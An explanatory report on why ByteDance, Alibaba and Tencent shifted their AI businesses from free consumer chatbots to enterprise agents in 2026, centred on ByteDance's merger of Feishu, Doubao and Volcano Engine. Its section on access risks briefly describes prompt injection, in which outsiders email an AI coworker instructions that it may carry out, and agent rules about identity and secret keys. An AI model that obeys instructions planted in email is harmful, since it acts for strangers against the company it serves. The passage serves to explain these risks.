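# Why ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent turned from AI user share to business customers in 2026

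## ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent before the turn to business customers

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are China's three largest internet companies. Each runs a free AI chatbot for the public and spent heavily to attract users, including on giveaways of cash and milk tea in February 2026. By the middle of that year, all three had begun to reorganise their AI businesses around companies that pay for AI at work. They sell these customers access to AI models. They also sell agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps using files, browsers and other software, whereas a chatbot only answers in text. The agents work inside or alongside the apps that Chinese office staff already use to chat, hold meetings and approve expenses. The companies hope to make money from AI this way, but sceptics think they have merely moved the same competition for users into the office.

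### How the three companies earn their money

None of the three companies relies on AI for its income. ByteDance owns the video app TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, and earns most of its money from advertising and shopping on them. It is private and publishes no full accounts, but Sacra's *ByteDance*, a profile for investors, estimates its 2025 revenue at $186 billion and its net profit at about $50 billion. Alibaba runs the shopping site Taobao, where it earns fees and advertising money from merchants, and has a large cloud computing business. Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat and earns its money from games, advertising and payments. CNA's *China's AI race is heating up. Can Tencent hold its ground?* (2026) names WeChat and games as the businesses that could still give it an edge.

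All three companies already reach nearly everyone in China who has a phone. The research firm QuestMobile counted 1.154 billion monthly users for Tencent's WeChat, 1.029 billion for ByteDance's Douyin and 983 million for Alibaba's Taobao (凤凰网科技, *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜*, 2026). *QuestMobile2026 中国移动互联网半年报告* (杨, 2026) reports that each company's apps together reached at least 1.259 billion of the 1.282 billion people on the mobile internet in June 2026. A chatbot could therefore bring them few new users. They wanted to own the app that people open first, which Caixin's *China's AI Titans Escalate Battle for Control of Digital Gateways* (2025) describes as the next "gateway" to search, messaging, shopping and navigation. If people started asking a rival's chatbot where to buy shoes, merchants would have less reason to advertise on Taobao.

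Each company also has a cloud unit, which rents out computing power and sells model-as-a-service (MaaS), which is access to an AI model over the internet, usually billed by the token. A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which models read and write. MaaS was the obvious way to charge businesses for AI, but the market was tiny before 2026. According to Caixin, the whole Chinese MaaS market came to 1.29 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 (a dollar bought about seven yuan), although that was more than five times the figure of a year earlier. ByteDance's cloud unit, Volcano Engine, led the market with 37.5%. Alibaba trailed ByteDance but was betting on the cloud. *Alibaba, Tencent's Expansion Into AI Creates Opportunities* (Liu and Guan, 2025) reported that Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would invest more than 380 billion yuan in cloud and AI infrastructure over three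 years, more than its capital expenditure of the previous decade.

| Company | Main income | Chatbot | Cloud unit | Workplace app | Office agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Advertising and shopping on Douyin and TikTok | Doubao | Volcano Engine | Feishu (Lark abroad) | Doubao Work |
| Alibaba | Online shopping, cloud computing | Qwen | Alibaba Cloud | DingTalk | QwenWork |
| Tencent | Games, advertising, payments | Yuanbao | Tencent Cloud | WeCom | WorkBuddy |

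### Feishu, DingTalk and WeCom

Staff use all three workplace apps to chat, meet by video, share documents, keep a calendar and send requests to their managers for approval. The apps differ because they have different origins.

Alibaba launched DingTalk in 2015 and built it around showing managers who has clocked in, who has read a message and which requests need a signature. Many small firms and schools adopted it. Tencent followed in 2016 with WeCom, which looks and works much like WeChat and connects to it, so a shop assistant or bank adviser can write from a company account to customers on ordinary WeChat. Much of its value to a business comes from this link to people outside the company. Feishu started as an internal tool at ByteDance, which offered it to other companies from 2019. It centres on shared documents and tables that teams edit together, which makes it the closest of the three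 to the software American technology companies use.

Workplace software is a good business in the United States, where its makers sell it as software-as-a-service (SaaS). Customers rent the program, usually for a fee per "seat", or employee licence. Chinese companies got most of this software for free. 高 and 陈 (2026) point out in *字节豆包日收入不足百万，Seedance毛利率达70%*, an article for the business outlet LatePost, that DingTalk, Feishu and Tencent Meeting kept their core functions free for years while Zoom was clearing a billion dollars a year on paid video meetings. They write that even well-paid financial analysts joke about the standard practice of having someone else start a new call when a free Tencent Meeting call reaches its one-hour limit.

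Feishu, DingTalk and WeCom all made some money, but none became a significant business compared with shopping, games or advertising. Feishu charged by the seat for fuller plans, DingTalk sold advanced editions and ran a marketplace for other firms' software, and WeCom charged for some of the tools companies use to manage their WeChat customers. 虎嗅网's *豆包40亿美金ARR，照样得面临终极叙事* (2026), an opinion piece on a Chinese business site, calls Feishu a growing business of limited size.

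Tencent Meeting, the company's video-call service and one of China's best-known pieces of office software, was bringing in roughly $250 million a year seven years after its launch. Tencent's operating profit in the first quarter of 2026 alone was about $11 billion. This estimate for Tencent Meeting comes from a comparison that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, made in November 2026. He said the annualised revenue of the new office agent WorkBuddy had passed $500 million, double that of Tencent Meeting, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent, ByteDance Tout AI Office App Gains as User Numbers Surge*. The WorkBuddy figure is seven days of sales scaled up to a year, not actual sales over a year.

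### The race for chatbot users, 2023 to spring 2026

ByteDance launched its chatbot Doubao in August 2023 and, like nearly every Chinese chatbot, it was free. The search company Baidu began charging for its own chatbot in November 2023 but gave up in April 2025, by which time the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek was offering the public an equally good one for free. 虎嗅网 reports that people at Baidu later called the attempt a strategic mistake, and the rest of the industry remembered it.

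In 2024, start-ups could still compete for consumers. Moonshot AI's assistant, Kimi, reached 36 million monthly users that November, but had fallen to 9.67 million by September 2025. Caixin links the smaller companies' retreat to rising marketing costs, which only the internet giants could afford.

Tencent came late and gained ground by using DeepSeek's models, which are open-weight, meaning that anyone may download and run them. It built them into its Yuanbao app on 13 February 2025, and the number of daily users rose tenfold within a week (Caixin, 2026). Tencent also promoted the app in the countryside with loudspeaker trucks and slogans painted on village walls. The lasting gain was smaller than the initial surge might suggest. Yuanbao had nearly 33 million monthly users in September 2025 (Caixin, 2026), while Doubao already had 157 million in August, according to QuestMobile data cited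 by Chow in *ByteDance chatbot Doubao still China's most popular AI app*.

ByteDance steered people to Doubao from Douyin and its news app Toutiao, so it did not need to pay to acquire most of these users. When Doubao passed 100 million daily users in December 2025, insiders told TechNode (2025) that the company had spent less on marketing it than on any other ByteDance product to reach that size. Alibaba had no comparable audience passing time in its apps that it could send to a chatbot. On 18 November 2025 it relaunched its chatbot under the name Qwen, which Asia Society noted had more than 100 million monthly users by early February.

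The Lunar New Year came next, when Chinese internet companies usually give away digital "red envelopes", a version of the traditional gifts of holiday cash. The expense looked sensible because Alibaba and Tencent had fought a similar battle over their payment apps about a decade earlier. George Chen, an analyst at the Asia Group, credits that battle with making Chinese online shopping grow so fast. "History is repeating," he says in Michigan Public's *China's AI chatbots are advanced and versatile* (2026), a report by NPR.

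In late January 2026, Baidu announced a campaign worth 500 million yuan and Tencent announced one worth one billion. Alibaba responded on 2 February with a three-billion-yuan campaign (RTHK, 2026). Tencent gave away cash inside Yuanbao. Alibaba handed out 25-yuan vouchers for food, drinks, cinema tickets or travel ordered through Qwen, to get people used to buying things by talking to a chatbot. ByteDance made Doubao the partner of the state broadcaster's New Year gala and offered cash of up to 8,888 yuan and 100,000 prizes, including robots and drones.

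The four companies spent more than they had pledged. Wallstreetcn's *Spring Festival AI Battle Review* (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that they spent more than eight billion yuan in total, over six times the revenue of the whole Chinese MaaS market in the first half of 2025. Alibaba alone spent more than five billion, since users placed about 200 million orders at 25 yuan each.

| Chatbot | Estimated spending (yuan) | Daily users before | Daily users at peak | Daily minutes per user |
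|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | More than 1.5 billion | 84 million | 144.5 million | Down 15% |
| Qwen | More than 5 billion | 17 million | 73.5 million | Down 51% at the lowest |
| Yuanbao | 1 billion | 7 million | 40.5 million | Down 32% |

Qwen's average daily use fell from 6.3 minutes per user to three, about long enough to order a drink, which suggests that many of the new users had come for that. Li Hao, a 19-year-old delivery driver, told NPR that he tried Qwen, got his milk tea, then went back to Doubao and never used Qwen again.

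Estimates of how many users stayed after the holiday differ. Morgan Stanley found that Yuanbao lost almost everything it had gained, that Doubao settled above its old level, and that Qwen held up best, though Alibaba had kept extending its vouchers until 3 March. The tracking site AICPB, cited in Reuters' *ByteDance's Doubao Won China's Holiday AI Chatbot Battle with 100 Million DAU* (2026), put Qwen's peak at only 30 million daily users, less than half of the other count, and Yuanbao's at 50 million. The gap is too wide to read much into any one figure for daily users, but both sources show Yuanbao falling furthest after the holiday and Qwen least.

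China's market regulator summoned seven large platform companies on 14 February and warned them against "excessive competition", according to Caixin's *China's Tech Giants Wage Lunar New Year Subsidy War* (2026).

According to QuestMobile, Doubao had 345 million monthly users in March 2026, 382 million in June and 419 million in September. Qwen had 166 million, 167 million and 158 million in the same months. *QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告* (杨, 2026) gives the September figures and also reports 181 million daily users for Doubao and 29 million for Qwen on the last day of that month. Qwen's daily users were up by some 12 million from 17 million in January, about a fifth of the increase it had reached at its peak. If the holiday campaign accounted for all of the remaining increase, Alibaba spent around 400 yuan per added daily user, while Doubao had more than doubled its daily users with far less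 spending.

Doubao's users also opened the app more often, an average of 72 times in September, compared with 38.7 times for Yuanbao and fewer than 20 for Qwen, according to 金融界's *豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次和时长首位，QuestMobile报告称AI入口大战接近尾声* (2026). QuestMobile concluded that the competition to be users' entry point to AI was nearly over. In November Lau told investors that Yuanbao had fallen short of the company's expectations and that Tencent had substantially reduced its spending on the app, according to TechNode's *Tencent cuts Yuanbao spending after AI app falls short of expectations* (2026).

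### Why a free chatbot loses money as it grows

ByteDance won the race for AI users, and its finances best explain why the companies went looking for other customers. An ordinary internet service is expensive to build but costs almost nothing to provide to one more person, so a company could give it away, attract a large audience and sell advertising. Chatbots don't fit this pattern because every answer requires inference, the running of a trained model on expensive chips. According to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China’s Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI*, more users mean higher costs, and no comparable network effect spreads them.

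The most widely repeated figures for Doubao come from a LatePost article of 16 June 2026 by 高 and 陈. They reported that the app, with more than 200 million daily users, took in less than one million yuan a day in the first half of the year, mostly from commission on shopping. They also estimated that by May its computing cost tens of millions of yuan a day. They based the estimate on Volcano Engine's public prices, the profit margin on the Doubao models and the habits of Doubao's users, and it could be far off. Other outlets have since repeated both numbers without distinguishing the reported revenue from the estimated cost.

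The estimate would have to be off by a factor of twenty or more to change the conclusion. Less than a million yuan a day spread over 200 million people is under half a fen each, a fen being a hundredth of a yuan. Computing costs ten fen per person even at 20 million yuan a day, the bottom of the range. 高 and 陈 estimate that the 15 to 20 minutes an average user spends with Doubao cost only a few fen if the user just types. Step-by-step reasoning, reading a photograph and talking by voice or video cost several times as much, in some cases tens of times. Computing costs can therefore rise faster than the number of users as the app improves and people find more to do with it. These figures exclude the data centres where ByteDance trains the models.

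The traffic shows some sign of that acceleration. ByteDance's models handled more than 50 trillion tokens a day in December 2025 and 180 trillion in June 2026, a total that Volcano Engine's president, Tan Dai, gave at a conference and that DoNews' *2亿人用不活一个豆包* (2026) repeats. That total includes use by business customers and ByteDance's own departments as well as the app, so it does not show how much of the increase came from people chatting for free.

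Shopping was supposed to make up the shortfall. ByteDance connected Doubao to Douyin's shops in October 2025, but by June 2026 the app was producing only about ten million yuan of sales a day, and ByteDance keeps only a commission on those. 高 and 陈 borrow an explanation from Huang Zheng, founder of the shopping company Pinduoduo: most people shop for pleasure, much as they would visit Disneyland, so they don't want an assistant to do it for them. This fits Doubao's sales, but it fits Qwen's less well. Users placed 200 million orders through Qwen in a few weeks, though Alibaba was paying for the tea they bought.

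Tencent's published accounts also indicate the cost. Its operating profit for the first quarter of 2026, before certain items, was 75.6 billion yuan, and Yicai Global reports that it would have been 84.4 billion without five new AI products. Yuanbao, the free chatbot, accounts for only part of the 8.8 billion yuan difference, even though the holiday giveaway fell in that quarter. The rest comes from Tencent's model and three products for programmers and office workers. Together, the five products reduced Tencent's profit by about a tenth, which it can afford.

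### Doubao's paid tiers

ByteDance began charging for part of Doubao on 24 June 2026, eight days after the LatePost article. 澎湃新闻's *财晓得丨豆包正式开始收费，AI公司都是怎么变现的？* (2026) described this as a move from burning money to earning it. The standard plan costs 68 yuan (about $10) a month, the next 200 yuan and the highest 500 yuan. ByteDance promises to keep the basic functions permanently free. Subscribers pay for functions that need a lot of computing, such as an "expert mode" and a mode for office tasks, so even in its consumer app ByteDance was charging mainly for work uses.

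The charge does not seem to have driven users away. 虎嗅网 cites an outside estimate that 6.1 million users left, 1.81% of the total, but says it is unverified. QuestMobile's monthly user count rose by 37 million between June and September. Over the same months, the average user opened the app 6.1% less often and spent 7.8% less time in it, though this could have many causes, including the school holidays.

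Subscriptions may not cover the cost of the free service. To cover 20 million yuan a day at the standard price, ByteDance would need almost nine million subscribers, or a little over 4% of Doubao's daily users. That could be possible, since 虎嗅网 quotes a figure from Tencent's research institute that about 9.8% of Chinese consumers who use AI pay for it. But subscribers want the most expensive functions, and part of every fee goes to running them. ByteDance does not publish how its model revenue divides between consumers and businesses, but the same article estimates from public clues that consumers supply less than a tenth of it and businesses supply the rest.

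### The Semafor reports of July and August 2026

Readers outside China heard of the change largely through short news items. In a typical one, the American news site Semafor reported on 31 July 2026 that China's tech giants were "deepening their push into AI for businesses" as they looked for profitable revenue. ByteDance had announced that week that it would bring its workplace tool closer to Doubao, and Alibaba and Tencent were "similarly looking to pivot toward the more lucrative enterprise market". According to Semafor, the companies had competed for market share at any cost for years, giving away technology, shopping vouchers and cash, and were still struggling to make a profit. Semafor also reported that ByteDance now had tiered prices like its Silicon Valley rivals, and that the lack of financial results had sent Chinese technology shares down.

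The second report, on 4 August, was shorter and blunter about the motive, saying that the companies were pushing into enterprise AI "to drive profits". It described Alibaba and Tencent as bundling their models into workplace tools and ByteDance as merging two product teams. Unlike the first report, it also said that a price war among model makers threatened to reduce margins. Alibaba was offering a powerful open-weight model for less than its American competitors charge, and DeepSeek was discounting even more steeply. Both reports end with the same quotation from a writer who thinks that an industry can lead the world in capability and remain "a poor place in which to seek market gains".

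Semafor reported only an aim. Neither item gives a figure for revenue or cost, or claims that any of the three companies has made money from selling AI to businesses. The remark about struggling to make a profit can only refer to AI, since all three companies are very profitable. The July report also credits ByteDance with the highest "annual AI revenue projection" among its peers. This probably refers to the figure of more than $4 billion for its model business in an internal ByteDance email of 30 July. That figure is annualised revenue, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year, not a forecast.

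## ByteDance's case: put the model, the agent and the workplace app in one business

ByteDance announced a reorganisation in the internal email of 30 July that gave the $4 billion figure. It split Feishu's staff, moving the people who build the app to the Doubao team and those who sell and support it to Volcano Engine. Liang Rubo, ByteDance's co-founder and chief executive, gave his reasons publicly on 15 September at Feishu's annual conference in Beijing, which he was attending for the first time.

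### Liang Rubo's argument

According to Wallstreetcn, Liang began by saying that agents became usable at the end of 2025 and that AI then began to spread faster in office work. An employee can use a chatbot without connecting it to the company's other software, by pasting in text and copying out the answer. But an agent that has to finish a job needs access to the people involved, to the place where they work and sometimes to other agents, and its results depend heavily on the model that runs it. Liang concluded that the agent, the model and the working environment have to fit closely together. ByteDance owned all three but had run them as separate businesses.

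Under the new arrangement, Doubao Work gives employees the agent, Feishu holds their company's information and tools, and Volcano Engine provides models, computing power and software for building more agents, according to the summary of the speech in 钛媒体's *字节跳动CEO梁汝波：豆包、飞书与火山引擎整合后，将加大企业市场投入* (2026). For example, a bank that wants its own agent for loan applications can build it on Volcano Engine and use it in Feishu. Liang also said that a company has to change how it works as a whole to benefit from AI, and that a single set of tools isn't enough.

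The business outlet 界面新闻 makes the case for the workplace app in more detail in *飞书与豆包工作首次协同亮相，字节加码AI办公* (2026). A model can write a meeting's minutes from the recording alone, but to act on the decisions it needs to know what the team agreed earlier, which files it may open, how far an approval has got, who must confirm the next step and where the result belongs. A company keeps this knowledge in years of chats, documents and approvals. It can buy a good model from many suppliers and build an agent quickly, but a rival supplier can't soon reproduce those records in its own system. The article also cites a 2025 McKinsey survey, in which only 21% of companies had fundamentally redesigned any workflows, as evidence that helping individuals work faster had not yet made organisations faster.

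The arrangement also suits ByteDance commercially. A seat brings in the same fee however much its user works, but every job a customer gives an agent uses tokens that ByteDance can charge for. Liang told the conference that ByteDance would put more resources into the business market.

Liang also argued from the history of information technology. He said it has peaked four times in 50 years, about 15 to 20 years apart, with the personal computer, the web, the mobile phone and now AI, and that the current peak is far larger than the others. "Workplace collaboration is poised for a qualitative leap," he said, according to Yicai Global's *China’s ByteDance to Invest More in Enterprise Market as AI Agents Mature* (2026). He cited Microsoft, which moved from Office to Office 365 to Teams and did well each time. He thinks Microsoft's position in office software has been even more secure than its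 position in operating systems, according to 财经网's *字节CEO称办公协同领域将迎质的飞跃* (2026).

Microsoft shows that a company can keep its office customers when the technology changes, but some of its rivals lost theirs. Lotus led the market for spreadsheets and WordPerfect the market for word processors in the 1980s, and both lost their lead when personal computers moved to Windows. Microsoft's customers were also used to paying for office software, unlike most customers in China.

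A larger gap in the argument is that an agent, a model and a workplace app can connect without belonging to the same company. Liang's reasons are good, but they only show that the three must connect. Feishu works with agents from other makers, and ByteDance advertises this. Common ownership does have some practical advantages, such as one login, one set of permissions and one sales team, and a company's IT department may care more about these than about which model scores highest.

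Common ownership also makes the office products dependent on how well ByteDance's own models perform. At an internal meeting in late July, its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly told the company's model researchers not to train on the outputs of competitors' models (a practice called distillation). He was willing to give up some short-term gains to avoid it, according to *张一鸣罕见现身，字节要干把大的* (陈 and 阳, 2026). If ByteDance's models fall behind for a while as a result, an office agent that relies on them probably will too.

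### The reorganisation, July to December 2026

Feishu had been one of ByteDance's six main business units since November 2021. On 30 July 2026, its product team merged with Doubao's under Zhao Qi, the head of Doubao. Xie Xin, Feishu's chief executive, now reports to Zhao.

Feishu's marketing, sales and customer service staff merged with the Volcano Engine team under Tan Dai. Two Feishu managers now report to Tan: Lin Chan, who runs sales, and Shi Zhijun, who runs strategy and marketing (杨, 2026, *字节跳动To B战略升级*). The combined unit, the Creativity Service Platform, sells access to models and office software, so one salesperson can offer a customer both. ByteDance said Feishu's existing products and services would not change.

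The products had started to merge before the teams merged. Employees could already use Doubao in Feishu's documents, search, chats and meetings, and some Feishu customers were testing a business edition of Doubao that Feishu's product team had helped build.

On 6 August, Liang explained the change at ByteDance's second all-hands meeting of the year. He said AI had advanced faster in productive work than the company expected, which had made business customers more important. 陈 and 阳 also report that he hopes Doubao will become a "trunk" business like Douyin, which supports ByteDance's shopping and local services.

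On 24 August, ByteDance also moved the teams behind TRAE, its AI tool for programmers, and Coze, its platform for building agents, closer to Doubao. Doubao Work launched the next day. It creates and edits web pages and Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. It can also operate a computer, divide a job among several agents and keep working in the cloud after the user closes the laptop.

At the September conference, ByteDance released Feishu 8.0, which it had rebuilt for agents, and Doubao Work Partner, an agent that a whole team shares. 爱范儿's *豆包工作和飞书，把中国第一个团队Agent拉进了工作群* (2026) calls Doubao Work Partner the first Chinese product like Claude Tag, an earlier shared agent from the American AI company Anthropic that works inside the office chat app Slack.

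At first, only selected companies could try the shared agent. On 3 December, ByteDance opened it to all of Feishu's business customers and renamed it "AI coworkers". New customers get a 14-day free trial, and ByteDance says more than 1,000 companies have connected to the service, according to TechNode's *ByteDance opens Doubao Work’s AI coworkers to enterprise customers* (2026). They include the noodle maker Master Kong, the drinks company Genki Forest and the Chinese arm of Bosch.

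ByteDance had begun to end free use by then. From November, it gradually moved AI coworkers onto the AI allowance that companies buy for Doubao Work and Feishu. A company's staff share the allowance, and the company can set a monthly cap.

### How an agent works inside Feishu

A language model starts each job without information about the company using it, so the software around it has to find the relevant material and add it to the text the model reads. In Feishu, that material includes chats, documents, calendars, meeting records, tasks and shared tables that work like small databases. An earlier Feishu agent, aily, gained access to all of these in July, subject to the user's authorisation, according to 潮汛网's *飞书 aily 完成重大升级* (2026). Doubao Work also shares Feishu's login, so employees do not have to upload project files or explain the project again, and conversations and finished work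 appear in both apps, according to 智东西's *飞书8.0全面拥抱Agent，豆包工作伙伴发布，字节持续猛攻企业Agent* (2026).

Doubao Work also takes on the employee's permissions. If she can't open the payroll folder, an agent working under her account can't open it either.

To change anything in Feishu rather than just read it, an agent has to call the app's functions. One way is through a command-line interface, a program that takes typed commands instead of clicks, which suits language models because they produce text. For example, an agent can write a command to find a free hour in a colleague's calendar. The program passes the command to Feishu and returns the answer as structured text, which the model reads before choosing the next command. Lark, as Feishu is called abroad, publishes instructions for agents that cover searching and sending messages, editing documents, uploading files, filling in spreadsheets and changing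 who can see a file.

Feishu offered agents 247 functions this way in March 2026 and 767 in version 8.0, according to 钛媒体's *飞书发布8.0及团队智能体豆包工作伙伴* (2026). In August, the program's documentation listed "200+ commands" and 26 sets of instructions for agents, across 18 areas of work (Lark, 2026). ByteDance is probably counting smaller units than whole commands. The rise shows how much of Feishu an agent can now operate, but not how reliably it does so.

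An employee logs in through a browser and approves access, so the agent never receives her password. According to the software directory entry *lark cli*, Feishu can also notify the agent of events as they happen. A new message can start a job without anyone opening the agent first.

Much of a company's work happens outside Feishu, in the systems that hold its orders, stock or production schedules. If such a system has an interface for other programs, the company can connect it and choose which operations to allow. If the system is too old to have one, the agent can open pages, click buttons and fill in forms on screen as a person would. The technology writer Zhang (2026) describes both methods in *入职要老板审批，上班是个「e 人」，豆包工作 AI 同事让我们离不开了*, after a test in Zhang's own newsroom.

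Zhang's newsroom set up an AI coworker much as it would register a new employee. The staff gave it a name, a picture, a department and a manager, and chose which colleagues it could work with. It appeared in the company directory after an administrator approved it. The AI coworker has its own identity and permissions, so it keeps working when the employee who set it up leaves.

The agent also has a shared team memory. The newsroom has rules for presenting model names, prices and test scores in articles. Any editor can correct the agent when it breaks one, and it then applies the correction for everyone. Administrators can read and edit what it has stored, and can save a successful method as a "skill" for colleagues to reuse. With a personal assistant, each colleague would have to copy the same instructions and upload the same files.

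Companies also need to limit and check what agents do. 杨 lists three safeguards in the business edition of Doubao: data isolation, which keeps information from people and systems that should not have it; permission controls; and security audits, which let administrators review what happened. For AI coworkers, a company can also cap spending and require the responsible person to confirm important actions, according to 上观新闻's *豆包工作向企业开放 “AI同事”，支持团队共用AI、协同开展工作* (2026).

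The identity under which an agent acts decides what it can reach:

| The agent acts as | What it can reach | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| An employee | Whatever that employee can open or change | It holds rights that the task does not need |
| An AI coworker | Whatever the company allows that coworker | It passes information between groups |
| A shared account in another system | Whatever that account can open or change | It does things for people who could not do them themselves |

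For outside systems, the company chooses between using the employee's own access rights and using a shared account. A shared account is easier to set up but makes it harder to tell afterwards who requested what.

### From a meeting record to a finished table

Wallstreetcn gives an example of the work that ByteDance has in mind. An employee has the record of a project meeting and asks the agent for a to-do list, an update from the business table and a dashboard that shows the result. With Feishu's functions, the job could run as follows:

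1. The agent opens the meeting record under the employee's account.
2. The model picks out each decision, the person responsible and the deadline. If the record says only that "Wang will send the new quote by Friday", the agent searches the project chat to find out which Wang and which quote.
3. The agent creates a task for each decision and assigns it to the right person.
4. It opens the project table, finds the matching rows, and changes the owners and dates. It adds rows for any new work.
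5. It builds a dashboard from the table and posts the link in the group chat, where the team can check it.

The second step is the hardest. The rest are mostly ordinary software operations, which will carry out an instruction even if it is wrong. Suppose someone at the meeting says that the launch could move to May, and the model records this as a decision. The task list, the table and the dashboard will then all show May, so a colleague who missed the meeting will have no reason to doubt the date.

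An AI coworker can also attend a meeting if the meeting's owner has turned on AI summaries and allowed agents to join. In Zhang's newsroom, editors used to find out halfway through a discussion that the person who knew the answer was absent. Now they can ask the agent, which checks the story table and other teams' chats while they move on to the next item. If information is missing, the agent messages the absent colleague.

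ByteDance's trial customers have given agents more demanding work. IM Motors, a carmaker, uses one in review meetings with suppliers to look up earlier conclusions and follow up on tasks. Preparation time for each topic's material fell from about half an hour to five minutes, according to company figures in 厚雪商业's *豆包开始卖AI同事：字节想让AI真正进入企业* (2026). Bosch's developers use an agent to collect customers' fault reports from several group chats, write them up and remind the people responsible.

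The dairy company Adopt a Cow uses four AI agents in its supply chain, one each for milk supply, production, shipping between warehouses and customer orders. If a production line breaks down, an agent takes the details from the chat, updates the records and works out which regions will run short. It then sends a proposed solution to the people in charge.

ByteDance chose these customers for a trial, so their examples show what is possible more than what is typical. A newsroom is also a low-risk place for a test, since a wrong date in a list of planned stories does little harm. Zhang makes a similar point about carmaking and medicine, where errors have very different consequences.

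### What can go wrong with access

Employee permissions were not designed for agents. According to 厚雪商业, an agent may need to read a file that it should not change, or draft a purchase order that it should not approve. It may notice a fault in production, but a person should decide whether to change the plan. An employee with all these rights can judge when to use them, but an agent working under her account lacks that judgement, so companies want a person to confirm important actions. That works as long as the person reads each request, and an employee who gets 40 a day may stop reading them.

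Shared agents create a different problem because they can leak information between teams. Zhang's newsroom put its AI coworker in several teams' chats so that it could use information from all of them. In a company where one of those chats is about redundancies, the agent could reveal what was said there to other teams. To prevent this, the software would have to check the access rights of the person asking as well as the agent's. It would also have to track where information ends up, because if an agent copies a figure from a restricted document into an open table, everyone who can see the table can see the figure.

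Some failures are hard to notice. An agent that uses Feishu's command-line tool can act either as a user or as a "bot", an application with its own identity that can reach only its own resources. According to Lark's rules for agents, a bot that asks for a user's data gets an empty result marked as a success, not an error message. An agent that looked up a manager's calendar this way could conclude that her week was free and fill it with meetings.

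The rules therefore require agents to check which identity they are using before they act, and forbid them to display secret keys in plain text. But these written instructions work only if the model follows them. Feishu's own permission checks are stronger protection because they apply whatever the model does.

Outsiders can also try to influence an agent by emailing it instructions, since AI coworkers can receive company email. Language models do not reliably distinguish between material they should read and orders they should follow, so the agent might carry out a stranger's request. An agent with wider permissions in Feishu could do more on the stranger's behalf.

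People also weaken the system. ByteDance dismissed 65 employees in its first disciplinary notice of 2026, which highlighted the lending of Feishu accounts and leaks of information, according to DoNews' *飞书*, a running list of news about the app. If an agent inherits an account's rights, anyone who borrows the account can also use the agent with those rights.

Xie Xin himself warned in March that agents become more dangerous as they become more powerful unless their makers solve the problems of security and trust. He said that a company using an agent takes on a responsibility, while an individual trying one out is exploring. The warning was partly a sales argument, since Feishu sells the controls, but the failures above support it.

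### OpenClaw and the rush to Feishu

Xie was responding to the sudden popularity of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run themselves and instruct through a messaging app. Feishu was the only Chinese messaging app it supported. This caused a surge in Feishu's users, an employee at a Chinese messaging company said in Caixin Global's *How ByteDance Pulled Ahead in China’s AI Race* (2026).

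Feishu was a good fit for OpenClaw because it already let outside software receive and answer messages and work with documents. A user could connect OpenClaw, message it like a colleague and have it put the results in a Feishu document. This made Feishu the obvious first choice for anyone who wanted to try the most talked-about agent of the moment from a Chinese work app, and ByteDance didn't need to advertise it.

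ByteDance followed quickly with its own versions of the "lobster", as Chinese users call OpenClaw. On 9 March, Volcano Engine released ArkClaw, which runs in a web page and connects to Feishu. Ten days later, Feishu released aily as its official lobster. The 247 functions for agents date from the same month.

Xie was still using the episode to promote Feishu in September, when he told the conference that it had been the first Chinese messaging platform to connect to OpenClaw. He also said that Feishu's command-line tool had almost six times as many stars on the code-sharing site GitHub as its rivals (李, 2026, *梁汝波现身！飞书8.0正式发布，上半年ARR增长为去年同期2.5倍*). Stars are free bookmarks, so they measure programmers' interest, not the number of paying companies.

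The same goes for the surge in users. The person who described it worked for a messaging company, gave no number in that account and did not say how many users stayed. Many were probably individuals trying out the agent, and Feishu charges only for its fuller plans. But the episode gave ByteDance some evidence for Liang's argument, because people who had a powerful agent still wanted a workplace app to use it in. It is also evidence that the agent and the app don't need the same owner, since ByteDance had not made the agent.

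### Feishu's growth

Feishu's annualised revenue was more than three billion yuan in 2025, according to the magazine Caijing, cited in *年化收入超30亿的飞书，成了豆包和火山的“小弟”* (丁, 2026). In the second quarter of 2026, it was more than double what it had been a year earlier, the fastest growth in Feishu's history. The app still lost money after computing, marketing and other costs.

Another figure from the September conference is that Feishu's annualised revenue grew 2.5 times as fast in the first half of 2026 as in the first half of 2025. This compares growth rates, not revenue levels, so if growth was around 100% this year, it was around 40% last year.

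Feishu is still small by ByteDance's standards. Twice the 2025 figure would be about six billion yuan, or less than $900 million. That is under half a percent of ByteDance's total 2025 revenue, which Sacra estimates at $186 billion.

ByteDance puts more weight on what new customers buy. More than nine in ten customers that joined in the first half of 2026 bought Feishu's AI products at the same time, according to 董 (2026), in *飞书发布“豆包工作伙伴”，梁汝波现身发布现场*. This high share for such new products supports the idea that AI helps sell the workplace app.

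Pricing may explain some of it. At the end of July, Feishu's website offered paid Doubao and Feishu plans together from 99 yuan a month. Bought separately, the Doubao plan started at 68 yuan per seat and the Feishu plan at 120 yuan, so a company that wanted only Feishu could pay less by taking Doubao as well. The offer may have come too late to affect most sales in the first half of the year, but it shows how a customer can count as an AI buyer without much interest in AI. The share also excludes existing customers and doesn't measure how often new ones use what they bought.

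The number of small and medium-sized companies using Feishu rose by 70% in a year. Feishu is also strong among large companies in new industries. 界面新闻 reports that Feishu serves 70% of China's 30 best-selling electric-car brands and eight of the ten largest sellers of AI robots. These companies spend heavily on research and reorganise often, so they have more use than most for shared documents and agents that can search them. A small factory that mainly wants to track attendance would gain less from Feishu's approach.

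Doubao Work also grew quickly. Three months after the launch, ByteDance reported more than eight million daily users and annualised revenue of over two billion yuan from business customers, according to 凤凰网科技.

### Feishu's place under Doubao

Some saw the reorganisation as a demotion for Feishu just as it was growing fastest. 丁's headline calls the app the "little brother" of Doubao and Volcano Engine. Feishu had lost its separate place in the company and control of its sales staff, and its chief executive, who dated from the founder's era, now reported to the head of a chatbot. The business had already been through difficult years, including large job cuts in 2024. In June 2026, a month before the reorganisation, a vice-president for products reportedly left to found an AI start-up.

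Liang answered these doubts at the September conference. He showed the audience a 2019 post in which he called Feishu the product he had held back the longest. Dong reports that ByteDance usually took about three months to bring a consumer product from approval to launch but spent three years on Feishu, though Wallstreetcn puts it at a little over two. Liang also said that ByteDance had always considered office software essential to a company. Commentators took his attendance, and the placing of Feishu's name before Doubao Work's, as a sign of support.

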